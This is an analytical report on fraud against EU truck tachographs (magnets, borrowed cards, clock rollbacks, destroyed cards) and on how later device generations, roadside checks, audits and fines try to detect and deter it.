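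Seals remained a weak point. The Commission found that no European standard set a minimum quality for them, so quality varied widely between countries. Some seals were fragile and easy to forge, and anyone could buy fakes online. Some newer devices did not legally need a seal, but hauliers attached one anyway to avoid fines from inspectors who didn't know the rule. That made real tampering harder to recognise.

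Anderson was right that attacks on the sensor would continue, but his 2020 account does not mention bogus vehicle units, and the Commission's list of attack types covers only the sensor and its cable. If drivers could already feed false motion data to a genuine vehicle unit, they had little reason to pay for a counterfeit.

### Borrowed and duplicate cards

The mass forgery of cards that Anderson expected does not appear in either account, either. He was alarmed by the Tachosmart cards because they relied on secrets shared across the whole system, so breaking one card would have let criminals make any number of others. The final design gave each card its own key pair and certificate, and Anderson had recommended cards with full public-key capability. In 2011, however, the Commission warned that the encryption was ageing and might in future let people alter the data on driver cards.

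Some drivers got an extra card by borrowing one from a friend who rarely needed it, perhaps because he mostly drove vehicles under 3.5 tonnes. Others applied in two countries, which is easy for people with two addresses. Anderson gives the hypothetical example of a Jean Moulin with addresses in Toulouse and Antwerp. According to the Commission, drivers could also declare a card lost or stolen and get another.

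All these cards are genuine, and the vehicle unit accepts them because it checks the card but cannot check who inserted it. A driver can therefore drive five hours on one card and five on another, and the vehicle unit will hold a consistent record of two drivers sharing the work. He gets the same result as the Dundee and Southampton drivers without needing a second truck or a colleague to meet halfway.

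To stop duplicate applications, the Commission set up TACHOnet, a messaging system that lets national card offices ask each other whether a person already has a card. In 2011 Portugal and Denmark had still not joined, and Lithuania answered fewer than 70% of requests. Checks could also fail if a driver gave his middle name in one country but not in another. In 2010 a product manager at the tachograph maker Stoneridge told Commercial Motor that the next generation would make it impossible to use duplicate cards. From 2018 member states had to share their data, but Anderson wrote in 2020 that many drivers had more than one card.

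The only overall estimates of these frauds come from two European associations of traffic police and road inspectors, TISPOL and Euro Contrôle Route. They told the Commission informally that magnets and similar devices accounted for around 30% of tachograph offences, and misuse of driver cards for around 40% of tachograph fraud. The two percentages may not be shares of the same total, since one refers to offences and the other to fraud. The Commission said it had no quantified data on signal manipulation.

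Polish roadside figures from about 2010 suggest a different order. *Possibilities of Manipulating Recommendations of Elements of the Digital Tachographs System* (Rychter, 2012) lists 371 cases of illegal interference with digital tachographs and 121 of a driver using the wrong card. This does not necessarily mean that Polish drivers behaved differently, since an inspector who finds a device has physical evidence, whereas a borrowed card works normally and its owner may cover for the driver. The two sources establish only that both frauds were common enough for the police to treat them as routine.

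### Workshops that could change the clock

Mechanics were a known risk well before the digital system. The European Commission's assessment states that "It is not possible to have security without trusted workshops." When member states chose workshops for digital tachographs, they started from the existing network and tried to exclude those with a history of fraud, which the Commission's research centre put at around 30%. Even an honest workshop can become dependent on a large customer after its approval. Some hauliers also had their own workshops, which seemed to be a particular problem in Germany.

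A workshop card can change the vehicle unit's clock. Mechanics need this to correct clocks that have drifted, but cheats can use it to destroy evidence. In Anderson's example, a mechanic turns the clock back from 10 July to 8 July, and the entries for 9 and 10 July become unreadable. The driver's own card would presumably still have the records for those days, so the trick is most useful to someone who drove without a card or on a borrowed one.

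In 1998 Anderson feared that forged cards would let people wipe a vehicle unit and reload its original keys, so that a record would "vanish without trace". The final system does leave a trace. Colak and colleagues note that the vehicle unit stores the five largest clock adjustments, with details of the workshop that made them. A two-day change would stand out, since honest corrections are normally a matter of minutes. An inspector may not be able to recover the missing days, but can see that someone removed them and which workshop's card they used.

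That helps only if an authorised person was using the card. Rychter advises inspectors to treat an unusually large number of calibrations as a possible sign of a lost or stolen workshop card, and to check whether the card was valid on the dates in the log. Britain requires mechanics to pass a criminal records check before they receive a workshop card. Anderson notes that the courts often convict the company instead, and that the wealthy owner of a crooked firm can simply start another and name someone else as director.

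According to the European Commission, audits rarely expose dishonest calibrations because a workshop can follow the rules while the auditor is there. The Netherlands found a better test, where an inspector turns up at random just after a calibration and has the mechanic repeat it.

### Breaking the card on purpose

Drivers exploited the rule for failed driver cards, which lets a driver whose card stops working drive for 15 days while he waits for a replacement. *Monitoring and Metering* describes how drivers destroyed their cards with electricity, for which a truck's own 24-volt supply is enough. This got rid of a record that might have incriminated the driver and gave him two weeks under looser rules.

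The fallback still leaves some evidence. The driver has to make printouts from the vehicle unit, which also keeps its own record for a year. But that record stays in the truck, so an inspector who stops the driver in a different truck a week later will not have it.

Static electricity destroys about 1% of driver cards a year, so it is hard to prosecute a driver for a single dead card. With some six million drivers, that would mean about 60,000 innocent failures a year, enough to hide the deliberate ones. Repeated failures are stronger evidence. If failures are independent, about one honest driver in 20,000 would lose two cards to static in the same year, or 300 people across Europe. A card office that counted replacements could pick out habitual offenders, but it could do little about someone who destroys a card once to hide a week of serious violations.

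Anderson compared the digital tachograph to a burglar alarm, which a thief can defeat by making it seem unreliable. He was right about the method but too pessimistic about the hardware. He had warned that up to 7% of common smartcards failed each year under heavy use in dirty surroundings, and failures that frequent would have given dishonest drivers far better cover.

### Less evidence and no breakdown

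On paper charts, an inspector with a microscope could read the truck's speed to the second for the whole day. He could compare the trace with the route and the delivery notes, and experienced officers learned to recognise charts that looked wrong. The digital system keeps such detail for only 24 hours of driving, and never on the driver's card. Drivers used to write down the town where they started and finished, but on the digital system they entered only the country, or in some cases the region. Anderson had warned in 1998 that losing this detail would remove the main way of detecting tampering, and enforcement officers told the Commission, as it prepared its 2011 assessment, that the loss had made enforcement harder.

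He most feared a general breakdown in control. He estimated that about 50 people a year died in Britain in heavy-vehicle crashes in which someone fell asleep, and that this might double if control broke down. Neither later account describes such a breakdown.

The European Commission and Anderson disagree about whether the digital system was better than the paper one. The Commission called it a success and said that police, enforcement authorities and hauliers widely believed it had reduced fraud. Anderson wrote in 2020 that it "wasn't an improvement" and cited officials who found unrealistic journeys about as easy to spot as before but the devices used to falsify the records harder to find. Both rely on opinion. The Commission admitted that quantitative evidence of a reduction was limited, and Anderson that nobody had collected fraud statistics comparing the two systems. In 2011 the Commission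 had only one national reporting round from the digital era, for 2007–2008, and member states' earlier figures were not precise enough to compare with it.

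## What did later tachographs add, and did it stop the fraud?

The European Commission revised the digital tachograph in 2009. The European Union then made a new generation, the smart tachograph, compulsory in new trucks in 2019, and an improved version compulsory in 2023. Most of the changes were aimed at frauds that police already knew about, such as using magnets, taking sensors off the gearbox and driving routes that nobody could check. In a 2011 assessment, the Commission said that the 2009 changes would make manipulation harder but not impossible.

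### Magnets and a second source of motion

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) applied from October 2011, but its main anti-fraud measures did not apply until October 2012. Those measures drew on a 2007 report by the European Commission's research centre on attacks against the motion sensor. New trucks got the protection about five years after officials had described the problem. The regulation did not require anyone to replace a working older device.

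It gave manufacturers two ways to deal with magnets. They could build a tamper-resistant sensor, which magnetic fields don't disturb, or a tamper-evident one, which reacts to a disturbing field so that the vehicle unit stores a sensor fault.

Even a magnet-proof sensor reads zero if someone takes it off the gearbox, so the regulation also requires the vehicle unit to check the sensor against at least one independent source of motion information. The Commission left the choice of source open and suggested satellite positioning, the mobile phone network or other moving parts of the truck.

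The regulation did not ban devices that alter data before encryption, but it required workshops to look for manipulation devices at every inspection and to keep a record of any they found, and of broken seals, for two years. If the vehicle unit has logged a suspicious event, the mechanic must also check that the sensor on the gearbox is the one paired with the vehicle unit. This would expose the gearbox simulator that Anderson described, because the sensor on the gearbox is not the paired one.

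Another change may have removed an everyday reason for using a magnet. Under the 2002 rules, a few seconds of movement made the whole minute count as driving. Since October 2011, the vehicle unit has recorded each minute as whichever activity took up the longest part of it, except that a minute between two minutes of driving counts as driving. A driver can now move his truck a few metres in a loading yard without the unit recording a minute of driving in the middle of his rest.

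### How the comparison works

The vehicle unit must log a "vehicle motion conflict" when the sensor reads zero speed but the second source shows movement for more than one uninterrupted minute. Manufacturers may also add a test for significantly different speeds when both sources show movement. The compulsory test covers the fraud that matters most for drivers' hours, since only a zero reading hides driving time.

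Suppose a driver stops his motion sensor from registering movement from 13:00 to 14:30 and covers 120 km. The vehicle unit detects the conflict soon after 13:01. Once the conflict ends, the log shows its start and end times, which cards were in the slots and how many similar conflicts occurred that day. The driver's activity record still shows an hour and a half of rest, because the rule requires the unit to log the conflict but not to correct the record. An inspector has to compare the record with the log to find the hidden driving.

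Until recently, there was a good chance that an officer would miss the conflict. The 2009 regulation forbade storing it on the driver card, so tachographs built to those rules record it only in the vehicle unit, and the card shows a normal break. The European Commission found in 2011 that officers often checked only the card, because downloading it took one to five minutes, compared with 15 to 60 for the vehicle unit.

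Honest drivers can trigger the log entry too. EU law classes motion conflicts as "events", which it defines as abnormal operation that "may result from a fraud attempt". A truck on a ferry or train stands still while its position changes. The tachograph has a setting for such crossings, but the driver must select it by hand and may forget. A worn sensor or damaged cable can make the tachograph read zero speed on a moving truck, and satellite signals that bounce off buildings can make a parked truck appear to move. The time and length of a conflict help to identify its cause. A 90-minute conflict that matches a ferry ticket is harmless, but the same conflict on a motorway needs another explanation, such as a failed sensor or a magnet.

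### Positions on a map

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) created the smart tachograph, which new vehicles have had to carry since 15 June 2019. Its satellite receiver is the second source for the comparison and also records the truck's position. The first version stores the position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of accumulated driving.

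This restored the evidence of location that inspectors had lost with the paper charts, and coordinates, unlike village names, can't be confused with one another. The Commission had considered locating trucks through the phone network, which was accurate enough (to between 100 and 1,000 metres), but every truck would have needed a paid subscription. A satellite receiver cost €5–10 per tachograph.

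A driver can delay the position record required by the three-hour rule by silencing the motion sensor, because the vehicle unit uses that sensor to count driving time. But the late position is then hard to reconcile with the recorded distance. Suppose a driver covers 240 km in three recorded hours and another 160 km in two hidden ones. The two stored positions are 400 km apart by road and perhaps 330 km apart in a straight line, which is farther than the truck could have travelled in the recorded 240 km.

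An inspector can see only these few positions. For privacy reasons, the law requires the tachograph to delete the other positions it uses to check the sensor, and no user may see them before then. The inspector can therefore see when a motion conflict occurred, but not the positions that triggered it.

The positions also show where the truck was, not who drove it. None of the redesigns prevents a driver from using a borrowed card.

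### What the roadside radio sends

The smart tachograph also has a short-range radio that lets an officer query a truck as it drives past. The Commission wanted it because random checks stopped too many honest drivers. It estimated that a third of the 4.5 million vehicle checks each year involved businesses that followed the rules, and that a check took 45 minutes. Before anyone had the equipment, a 2011 report from the Commission's research centre, *Possible Application of Short Range Communication Technologies in the Digital Tachograph System*, forecast that radio would increase the number of vehicles officers could screen about tenfold.

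The officer's reader requests the data, and the officer needs a control card to decrypt them. The *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014*, a guide for inspectors, lists the items. Associations of enforcement bodies (CORTE), transport workers (ETF) and hauliers (IRU) wrote it for the Commission with a consultancy, SQUARIS. Nine items are true or false, such as whether a motion conflict occurred in the last ten days, and the others are mainly numbers, times and dates. The table shows some of the items, each with a fraud it could reveal and an innocent cause that could produce the same answer.

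| What the radio sends | Possible fraud | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle motion conflict | Silenced or detached sensor | Ferry crossing that the driver did not enter |
| Sensor fault | Magnet | Broken sensor |
| Number of power interruptions | Pulled fuse | Repair or flat battery |
| Latest clock adjustment | Clock turned back to destroy records | Correction of a clock that had drifted |
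| Driving without a valid card | Hidden hours | Card that failed on the journey |
| Second driver card in the slot | Borrowed card | Co-driver asleep in the bunk |
| Dates of the last two calibrations | Dishonest workshop | New tyres |

The radio therefore reports the motion conflict to the officer without a long download. It also sends the date, the time and the speed that the tachograph is recording. That speed is probably the strongest evidence in the message, because the officer can compare it with his own measurement. If the tachograph sends a speed of zero while the truck passes him at 80 km/h, the recorded speed is wrong.

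The second version of the smart tachograph adds daily, weekly and fortnightly driving times. These help find drivers who openly exceed the limits, but they don't expose those who hide their driving from the sensor, because the vehicle unit calculates the totals from the sensor's data.

The law prohibits automatic fines based on the radio data. An officer may use the data to decide which vehicles to stop, but must establish any offence in the check that follows. The officer's equipment must delete the data within three hours unless they suggest manipulation, and if the check doesn't confirm that suspicion, the officer must delete them then. The Commission had rejected a more ambitious plan to download complete records by radio and inspect trucks entirely from a distance. Under that plan, drivers would have had no chance to explain an odd but lawful record before being punished for it.

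Many flags probably went unread at first. The first trucks with the radio were on the road in June 2019, but member states did not have to equip their officers to read the flags until 18 August 2024, and then only "to an appropriate extent".

### Authenticated signals and border crossings

Cheats could now attack the satellite receiver too. It calculates its position from the signals of several satellites, so a transmitter that imitates those signals can make it calculate a false position. If a driver silenced the motion sensor and also fed the receiver fake signals that made the truck appear parked, the two sources would agree and the vehicle unit would log no conflict.

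The second version of the smart tachograph, required in new vehicles since 21 August 2023, is supposed to prevent this by checking that the signals are genuine. The check relies on a service from Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, that lets a receiver authenticate its navigation messages. The service was not ready in time, so the first devices went into trucks without the check, and a workshop has to upgrade them later.

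Authentication does not help if the signal is missing, as it is when a truck is in a tunnel or its driver has blocked the receiver. In that case, the law allows the tachograph to record the nearest point where it has reception. The radio message gives the time of the last authenticated position, so an officer can at least see whether the truck has gone unusually long without one.

The second version also records every border crossing automatically, with the position, time, odometer value and whether the position was authenticated. Drivers previously had to record the country manually. The change was mainly meant to enforce rules on foreign hauliers' access to national markets and on the pay of drivers working abroad, but it also helps against tampering, because an inspector can compare the position at each crossing with the distance recorded so far. Loading and unloading provide the same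 check, but the driver has to tell the device about them.

### New cryptography for trucks already on the road

In 2011 the Commission acknowledged that the law had no way to keep up with advances in code-breaking. Some of the digital tachograph's security mechanisms were already weaker than certifiers required for new equipment. If certifiers had refused to approve any more devices, manufacturers could not have supplied tachographs for new trucks. As a stopgap, the 2009 regulation let authorities go on approving devices with outdated cryptography where no lawful alternative existed, but the Commission then had twelve months to start a procedure to restore the original level of security.

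The smart tachograph brought the permanent replacement. Europe could not change every truck and card at once, so it made the generations compatible. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799, Annex IC* (2016) required new cards to work in old vehicle units and allowed drivers to use their old cards in new units. However, a first-generation workshop card, the most powerful type of card, cannot calibrate a smart tachograph.

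The old cards then went out of use mainly by expiring. Workshop cards last a year, so the old ones were gone by the middle of 2020. Driver cards last up to five years, so the last old ones should have expired around the middle of 2024, without a recall. A smart tachograph also rejects a driver's old card once he has inserted his new one in that same tachograph, which stops him from using the two cards as separate identities in the same truck.

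Vehicle units have no such short expiry date. A new card in an old vehicle unit has to use the old cryptography, because the unit doesn't support any other. The protection of a day's record therefore depends on the older device, and outdated security stays in use for as long as the old units do.

### Which trucks had to change, and when

In 2011 the Commission considered replacing the paper tachographs but dropped the idea, because fitting a digital device to an old truck was difficult or impossible and would have been very expensive. The 2016 rules gave vehicles in international transport 15 years to change to a smart tachograph. A 2020 amendment to the 2014 regulation cut years off that period and required the second version of the smart tachograph. Its deadlines run from August 2021, when the technical rules for that version entered into force, which gives the dates in the guide by CORTE,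 ETF, IRU and SQUARIS.

| Tachograph | Compulsory in new vehicles from | Last date in international transport |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1986 | 31 December 2024 |
| Digital, original design | 1 May 2006 | 31 December 2024 |
| Digital, first revision | 1 October 2011 | 31 December 2024 |
| Digital, with second source and magnet protection | 1 October 2012 | 31 December 2024 |
| Smart, first version | 15 June 2019 | 18 August 2025 |
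| Smart, second version | 21 August 2023 | Still current |

Paper and digital tachographs therefore operated side by side in international transport for more than 18 years. By the end, six kinds of device were in use, each with different protection against the same frauds, so a haulier who wanted to cheat could choose an old truck with a weaker device.

The duty to replace older tachographs covers only vehicles that operate outside the member state where they are registered. A truck from 2005 that never leaves its own country may still use paper charts, and one from 2010 may keep a digital tachograph without a second source of motion data until the device wears out.

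Since 1 July 2026, vans of any age that weigh more than 2.5 tonnes and carry goods commercially across borders have also needed a second-version smart tachograph. The haulage news site trans.info reported that in the first checks afterwards, German police found three vans without one, fined the drivers and barred the vehicles from continuing. The extension might also make it a little harder to borrow a card, since some van drivers who once had no use for their cards now need them every day.

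### Security flaws and new cases

Some of the newest tachographs already need security updates. The 2014 regulation requires manufacturers to test their equipment for weaknesses throughout its life, at least every two years, and certifiers to confirm that nobody can exploit known weaknesses with publicly available knowledge. In 2026 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Mandatory security software updates*, a list of approved second-version tachographs with security vulnerabilities. It covers one model from Continental, which must be updated from 15 July 2026, and one from Stoneridge, which must be updated from 1 September.

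The flaws affected tachographs from both companies, which together supply practically the whole European market, according to the hauliers' association IRU (2026). The list identifies the affected software versions but doesn't explain what an attacker could do with the flaws or show that anyone had used them.

A workshop can install the update at the truck's next periodic inspection, which may be up to two years away, so a truck that passed its inspection in early July 2026 could run the vulnerable software until the summer of 2028. Cost may also cause delay. Stoneridge pays for its own updates, but trans.info's *Mandatory tachograph security updates are coming. But who should pay?* reports that Continental's successor, Aumovio, charges hauliers for them through vouchers. IRU and a Polish hauliers' association object that customers should not have to pay to repair a device that the authorities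 approved.

The recent evidence of tampering on the road consists of individual cases. trans.info's *Routine roadside check in Germany ends with €30,000 fine* reports that German motorway police and transport inspectors found a concealed switch in an almost new truck. The switch made the tachograph record rest while the driver was driving, and it also disabled important safety systems. Every truck newly registered in the EU since June 2019 has had to carry a smart tachograph, so this one very likely did. If so, someone had found a way to record false rest despite the second source. The vehicle unit may have logged a conflict, but a log entry doesn't prevent the fraud.

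In a French case, also reported by trans.info, a truck travelled 634 km but its tachograph recorded only 301. If the tachograph recorded nothing for part of the trip, the missing 333 km would be about four hours of unrecorded driving at 80 km/h. If it recorded about half the true speed throughout, the driver's recorded hours would be roughly correct. The distances alone don't show which of these happened, or which generation of tachograph the truck had.

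Cases like these prove that drivers and hauliers still falsify records, but they don't show whether the redesigns made this rarer. Finding out would require counting manipulated trucks by type of tachograph, in checks that don't target suspicious vehicles. The radio makes such a count harder to get because it is meant to direct officers to suspicious trucks first.

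## How much tachograph fraud do inspectors catch, and what deters it?

The official figures on tachograph fraud, which member states send to the European Commission every two years, are counts of the offences that officers found. For 2007–2008, member states reported around 300,000 offences concerning recording equipment in nine million roadside checks, or about one for every 30 checks. In its 2011 assessment, the Commission took this to mean that tachographs were being misused or manipulated in 3% of the trucks. TISPOL and Euro Contrôle Route, the police and inspectors' associations, told the Commission informally that British authorities found fraud or manipulation in 10–20% of their roadside checks.

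British inspectors found three to six times as much fraud per check as the European average, but British drivers were probably not that much more dishonest. The inspectors sometimes shadowed a suspect truck across the country, and officers who choose trucks that carefully will find more fraud per check. The British and European figures may also measure different things.

### Fraud, faults and missing paper

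The European Commission's *Implementation in 2021-2022 of Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2024) reports that member states found about 3.03 million offences against the rules on driving hours and tachographs in those two years. Offences on recording equipment made up 12% of them. That category includes broken tachographs as well as manipulated ones, so some of these offences may not have involved fraud.

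An accompanying document, the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024), separates incorrectly functioning tachographs from manipulation and misuse at the roadside. Each accounted for 6% of the offences found there. Officers found about 1.53 million roadside offences among 3.56 million vehicles, so there were roughly 92,000 cases of manipulation and misuse, or one for every 39 vehicles. If the 2007–2008 category was as broad as the later one, the 3% figure also included many faulty devices.

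Even the split between faults and manipulation is rough. In 2019–2020 faults had made up 9% of roadside offences and manipulation 4%. The later rise in manipulation may be real, but the combined share hardly changed, so officers may instead have classified more doubtful cases as manipulation. "Misuse" is also a broad term that can include driving on a colleague's card.

Some fraud is probably counted under a different offence, missing records of driving time, which accounted for 19% of the offences at the roadside and 35% of those at company premises. A driver who has lost a paper chart and a ghosting driver who has hidden one both commit this offence, and the officer often can't tell them apart.

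### Why the true rate is unknown

Two errors distort the figures in opposite directions. Officers prefer to stop trucks that look suspicious, which makes fraud seem more common than it is. They also miss fraud in the trucks they do stop, which makes it seem rarer. A reported rate of 3% is compatible with very different fleets:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks on the road | 1,000 | 1,000 |
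| Trucks with a falsified record | 10 (1%) | 50 (5%) |
| Trucks that officers stop | 100 | 100 |
| Falsified records among those | 4 | 15 |
| Cases that officers recognise | 3 | 3 |
| Reported rate | 3% | 3% |

In 2011 the European Commission tried to correct for both errors. Officers had found breaches of the rules on drivers' hours or tachographs in about 9% of the vehicles they checked, and roughly a quarter of those vehicles had breached the tachograph rules. The Commission assumed that roadside checks find twice the true rate, so it cut the 9% to 5% for the whole fleet. It cut the rate for tachograph offences only slightly, to 2%, because officers miss so many of them. Both adjustments were guesses, and the Commission called them conservative. It then calculated that 180,000 vehicles were in breach of either set of rules and 45,000 of the tachograph rules, but applying its rates to its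 own fleet figure of six million vehicles gives 300,000 and 120,000.

Differences between countries and sudden changes over time suggest that the figures depend heavily on how officers work. In 2021–2022, Polish authorities found 9.57 offences per 100 working days checked (one day of one driver's records), while Romanian authorities found 0.18, although Romania checked a far larger share of its drivers' days than any other country. Slovenia's roadside rate rose from 2.69 to 44.67 in two years, and recording-equipment offences found at company premises across the EU rose from 26,926 to 192,810 over the same period. Drivers can't have changed their habits that quickly. Manipulation and misuse made up 39% of roadside offences in Malta, the highest share of any country, but officers there recorded the type of tachograph for only 22 vehicles.

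The Brussels Times' *Sharp increase in driving offences over 2025* (2026) reports that Belgian inspectors checked 20,456 trucks and buses in 2025, almost a third fewer than in 2015, but found 75% more offences against the rules on driving and rest. Drivers may be breaking the rules more often, or inspectors may have become better at choosing whom to stop. The figures don't show which explanation is right, or how many of the offences involved a falsified record.

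### How inspectors find a cheat

The easiest signs of tampering to find are in the speed record, which jumps suddenly if a driver disables the motion sensor while moving. Anderson's *Monitoring and Metering* reproduces a paper chart on which the speed goes from zero to over 100 km/h at several places around 11 a.m. A loaded truck can't accelerate like that, so the jumps show that someone had cut the power or opened the instrument. A digital tachograph's second-by-second speed data show the same kind of jump, provided an officer reads them before new driving overwrites them. The European Commission lists unrealistic acceleration and braking as one of three signs an officer can find at the roadside, along with broken seals and logged events.

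If the record is consistent, the inspector needs evidence from outside the truck. Suppose a toll ticket shows that a truck entered a motorway at 08:10 and left it 270 km later at 11:20, while the tachograph shows a 45-minute break in between. Covering that distance without a break takes a plausible average of 85 km/h, but with the break it takes about 112 km/h, which is faster than the truck's speed limiter allows. The driver therefore didn't take the break, even though the record is intact and its signature is valid.

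Italian authorities use toll data to prosecute drivers whose average speed between two toll booths was over the limit. Anderson notes that truck drivers often park just before Italian toll booths, presumably to lower their average speed. British number-plate cameras could allow the same comparison of time and distance. Fuel receipts and delivery notes give less precise times but are still useful, because they involve a filling station or customer, so a driver can't easily make them match a false record.

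None of this evidence shows where the device that falsified the record is. Fraudsters put such devices in places that are hard to reach, as the motion sensor is, so officers rarely see them at the roadside and have to send the truck to a workshop for a closer examination, which helps only if the workshop is honest.

### Roadside checks and company audits

A roadside officer sees one driver, one truck and the last few weeks of records. In 2021–2022 the average roadside check covered about 19 working days per driver. The average audit at company premises covered about 68, and auditors can also compare all the drivers' records with the payroll, which can expose ghosting.

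The statistics seem to favour audits. Across the EU, officers found 3.81 offences per 100 working days at company premises and 2.11 at the roadside. The European Commission concluded that audits were more efficient. But the average conceals large differences between countries:

| Country | Offences per 100 days checked, roadside | Offences per 100 days checked, company premises |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.64 | 16.80 |
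| Poland | 3.71 | 17.90 |
| EU average | 2.11 | 3.81 |
| Austria | 7.70 | 0.83 |
| Greece | 11.51 | 0.04 |
| Slovenia | 44.67 | 0.66 |

The Dutch result is the best evidence for audits. Dutch inspectors have long preferred to visit companies and check their delivery documents, timesheets and fuel records. Between the two reporting periods, they increased the share of working days that they checked at company premises from 14% to 69%, and their overall offence rate rose from 2.73 to 11.80. More than half of the offences they found in companies concerned recording equipment. In Austria, Greece and Slovenia, however, audits found very little. Auditors there may have been less thorough or less well equipped, or hauliers may have tidied up their records before a visit. The figures also measure offences per day of records, not per hour of an officer's work, so they don't really show whether audits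 are more efficient.

Audits are also rare. Authorities visited 84,128 companies in the two years. The European Commission estimated in 2011 that the tachograph rules applied to about 930,000 operators. If that is still roughly right, the average company is audited about once every 22 years. Roadside checks are more frequent. Authorities checked 3.56 million vehicles in the two years, and the fleet is around six million, so the average truck is stopped about once every three years. In all, authorities examined 4.7% of the days that drivers worked, so a driver who falsifies one day's record has about a 95% chance that no officer will look at it.

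### Working across borders

Hauliers can make detection less likely by operating in several countries. A driver who travels between France and the Netherlands can keep his documents at a depot in France, where Dutch inspectors can't inspect them. Dutch-style audits therefore work best against Dutch companies, while foreign companies face mainly roadside checks in the Netherlands.

The same driver could also escape punishment. In Britain, a prosecution used to reach a local magistrates' court some months after the inspection, and according to *Monitoring and Metering* foreign drivers often didn't appear. Since March 2018 British inspectors have been able to fine drivers at the roadside for hours offences from the previous 28 days, wherever the driver committed them, so a foreign driver no longer has to come back for a court date.

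In September 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a member state could not penalise a driver for breaching the tachograph regulation in another member state, although the law did allow this for breaches of the driving-hours limits. A Dutch officer who could prove from the record that a driver had used a magnet in Spain the day before therefore couldn't fine him for it. The court recognised that this might harm road safety and working conditions, but said that only the legislature could change it. The Dutch authorities complained to the Commission about the gap. The European Parliament's *Minimum requirements on minimum breaks and daily and weekly rest periods* confirms that a revised regulation closed it from 22 May 2024, so the country that detects the offence can now prosecute it.

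Foreign trucks made up 36% of the vehicles checked at the roadside in 2021–2022, but foreign drivers committed 49% of the offences found, about 1.7 times as many per vehicle checked as for domestic trucks. Hauliers may cheat more when they are far from their own authorities. But foreign trucks are also more often on long journeys, where the limits on driving time matter most, and officers may deliberately target them.

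### Signed records in court

British courts had no approved way to check the digital tachograph's signatures, although these should have made prosecution easier. Once the police went back to using sealed copies of disks, courts had to rely on an officer's word that he had handled the copy properly, as they would for a paper document.

Even a signature that the court can check shows only that the vehicle unit recorded four hours of rest, not that the driver rested. If he had put a magnet on the sensor, the signature would still be valid and his lawyer could cite it, so the prosecution would need the device itself or outside evidence such as a toll ticket. The signature mainly helps against a haulier who edits the downloaded file, a cruder fraud than falsifying the motion data before the vehicle unit records them.

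### Does cheating pay?

Penalties vary widely. In Denmark, according to the European Commission, fines for a single infringement range from 500 to 6,000 kroner (about €70 to €800) for a driver and from 1,000 to 12,000 kroner for a company. Estonia fines drivers up to €400 for damaging a tachograph or failing to use one. Dutch fines range from €100 to €10,375, depending on how serious the infringement is. In 2022 Lithuania raised its penalties for misusing tachographs and breaking the rules on hours to between two and five times their earlier level, and it now treats driving on another person's card as seriously as manipulating a tachograph. The German case of the concealed switch ended in a €30,000 fine.

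Whether such fines deter a haulier who thinks only about money depends on a simple sum. Cheating pays when

G > p × F,

where G is the gain from a year of cheating, p is the chance of being caught during that year, and F is everything that being caught costs. The chance of being caught is itself a product of two numbers, the chance of a check and the chance that the check exposes the fraud.

The table works this out for two frauds. The chances of a check come from the European averages above, and the other numbers are plausible illustrations. In the first fraud, the driver of one truck blocks his sensor's signal for 200 hours a year, and each hour saves the haulier €25. In the second, a company runs two trucks with two drivers instead of four and saves two salaries of €40,000 each. The second fraud looks legal at the roadside, so its chance of a check includes only audits.

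| | Silenced sensor | Ghosting |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in a year (G) | €5,000 | €80,000 |
| Chance of a check | 30% | 4.5% |
| Chance that the check exposes the fraud | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of being caught (p) | 6% | 2.25% |
| Penalty at which cheating stops paying | about €83,000 | about €3.6 million |

On these numbers, every fine mentioned above is too low to deter fraud. A fine of €30,000 would deter the haulier with the silenced sensor only if his chance of being caught rose from 6% to about 17%, and a fine of €10,375 only if it rose to 48%. The authorities could raise the chance that much for a haulier they already suspect. If they stopped his truck once a year and had a 60% chance of exposing the fraud each time, a penalty of just over €8,000 would be enough.

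However, one check can expose several infringements, each with its own fine, and the truck may have to stay where it is. A haulier can also lose the "good repute" it needs to keep its licence if the infringements are serious. If losing the licence cost a small company €500,000, the expected loss from silencing the sensor would be €30,000 a year, six times the gain. The expected loss from ghosting would be about €11,000, still far below the gain of €80,000.

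Company-wide penalties work better against large fleets. If a company silenced the sensors on 20 trucks, and each had an independent 6% chance of being caught, officers would have about a 71% chance of catching at least one in a year. A company-wide penalty of about €141,000, or €7,000 per truck, would then cancel the gain. But few hauliers are that large. In 2011, at least 80% had fewer than ten employees in almost every member state.

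The calculation assumes that the same person gains from the fraud and pays the penalty. If the haulier gains and the driver pays the fine, F is close to zero for the haulier, unless the driver refuses to cheat. Denmark addresses this by fining companies separately, though the fines are low. The gain also depends on wages. Labour made up 30–40% of a haulier's operating costs in 2011, and the European Commission assumed that hauliers with a higher labour share had more reason to cheat.

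The penalty must also rise with each further day of cheating, or a driver who has already broken the rules has no reason to stop. A March 2021 ruling by the Court of Justice weakened this kind of deterrence. If a driver can't produce his charts for several days in the period covering the current day and the previous 28, the authorities may find only one infringement and impose only one penalty. A member state can make that penalty heavy, but if it doesn't rise with the number of missing days, a driver who has hidden one chart faces no extra penalty for hiding ten more.

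Drivers and hauliers cheat less than this calculation predicts. If everyone acted on it, nearly all trucks would carry a device, and nothing in the official figures suggests that. Many people obey the law because they think they should, or because they are afraid of falling asleep at the wheel. Anderson found that most people won't cheat on public-transport tickets or electricity meters unless someone makes it seem easy and safe by selling the method on a large scale. Sellers of interruptors and magnets made tachograph fraud seem easy and safe to truck drivers in the same way.

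There is little direct evidence on whether higher fines reduce offences. Bulgaria told the Commission that raising some sanctions had reduced traffic offences, but its reported rate of hours and tachograph offences rose from 0.1 to 0.2 per 100 working days. Some member states said that frequent checks made employers and drivers more familiar with the working time rules and changed their behaviour, but they gave no figures either.

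### Better devices or more inspectors?

Anderson saw no improvement in the digital tachograph, and concludes in *Monitoring and Metering* that what was needed "wasn't whizzy technology but more enforcement". In 2011 the European Commission wrote that enforcement officers widely agreed that the digital tachograph was "a great improvement" because it recorded driving data in a "tamper-proof way". The officers' opinion deserves some weight because they had used both devices, but "tamper-proof" is wrong, since a heading in the same document calls the system "still vulnerable to manipulation and fraud".

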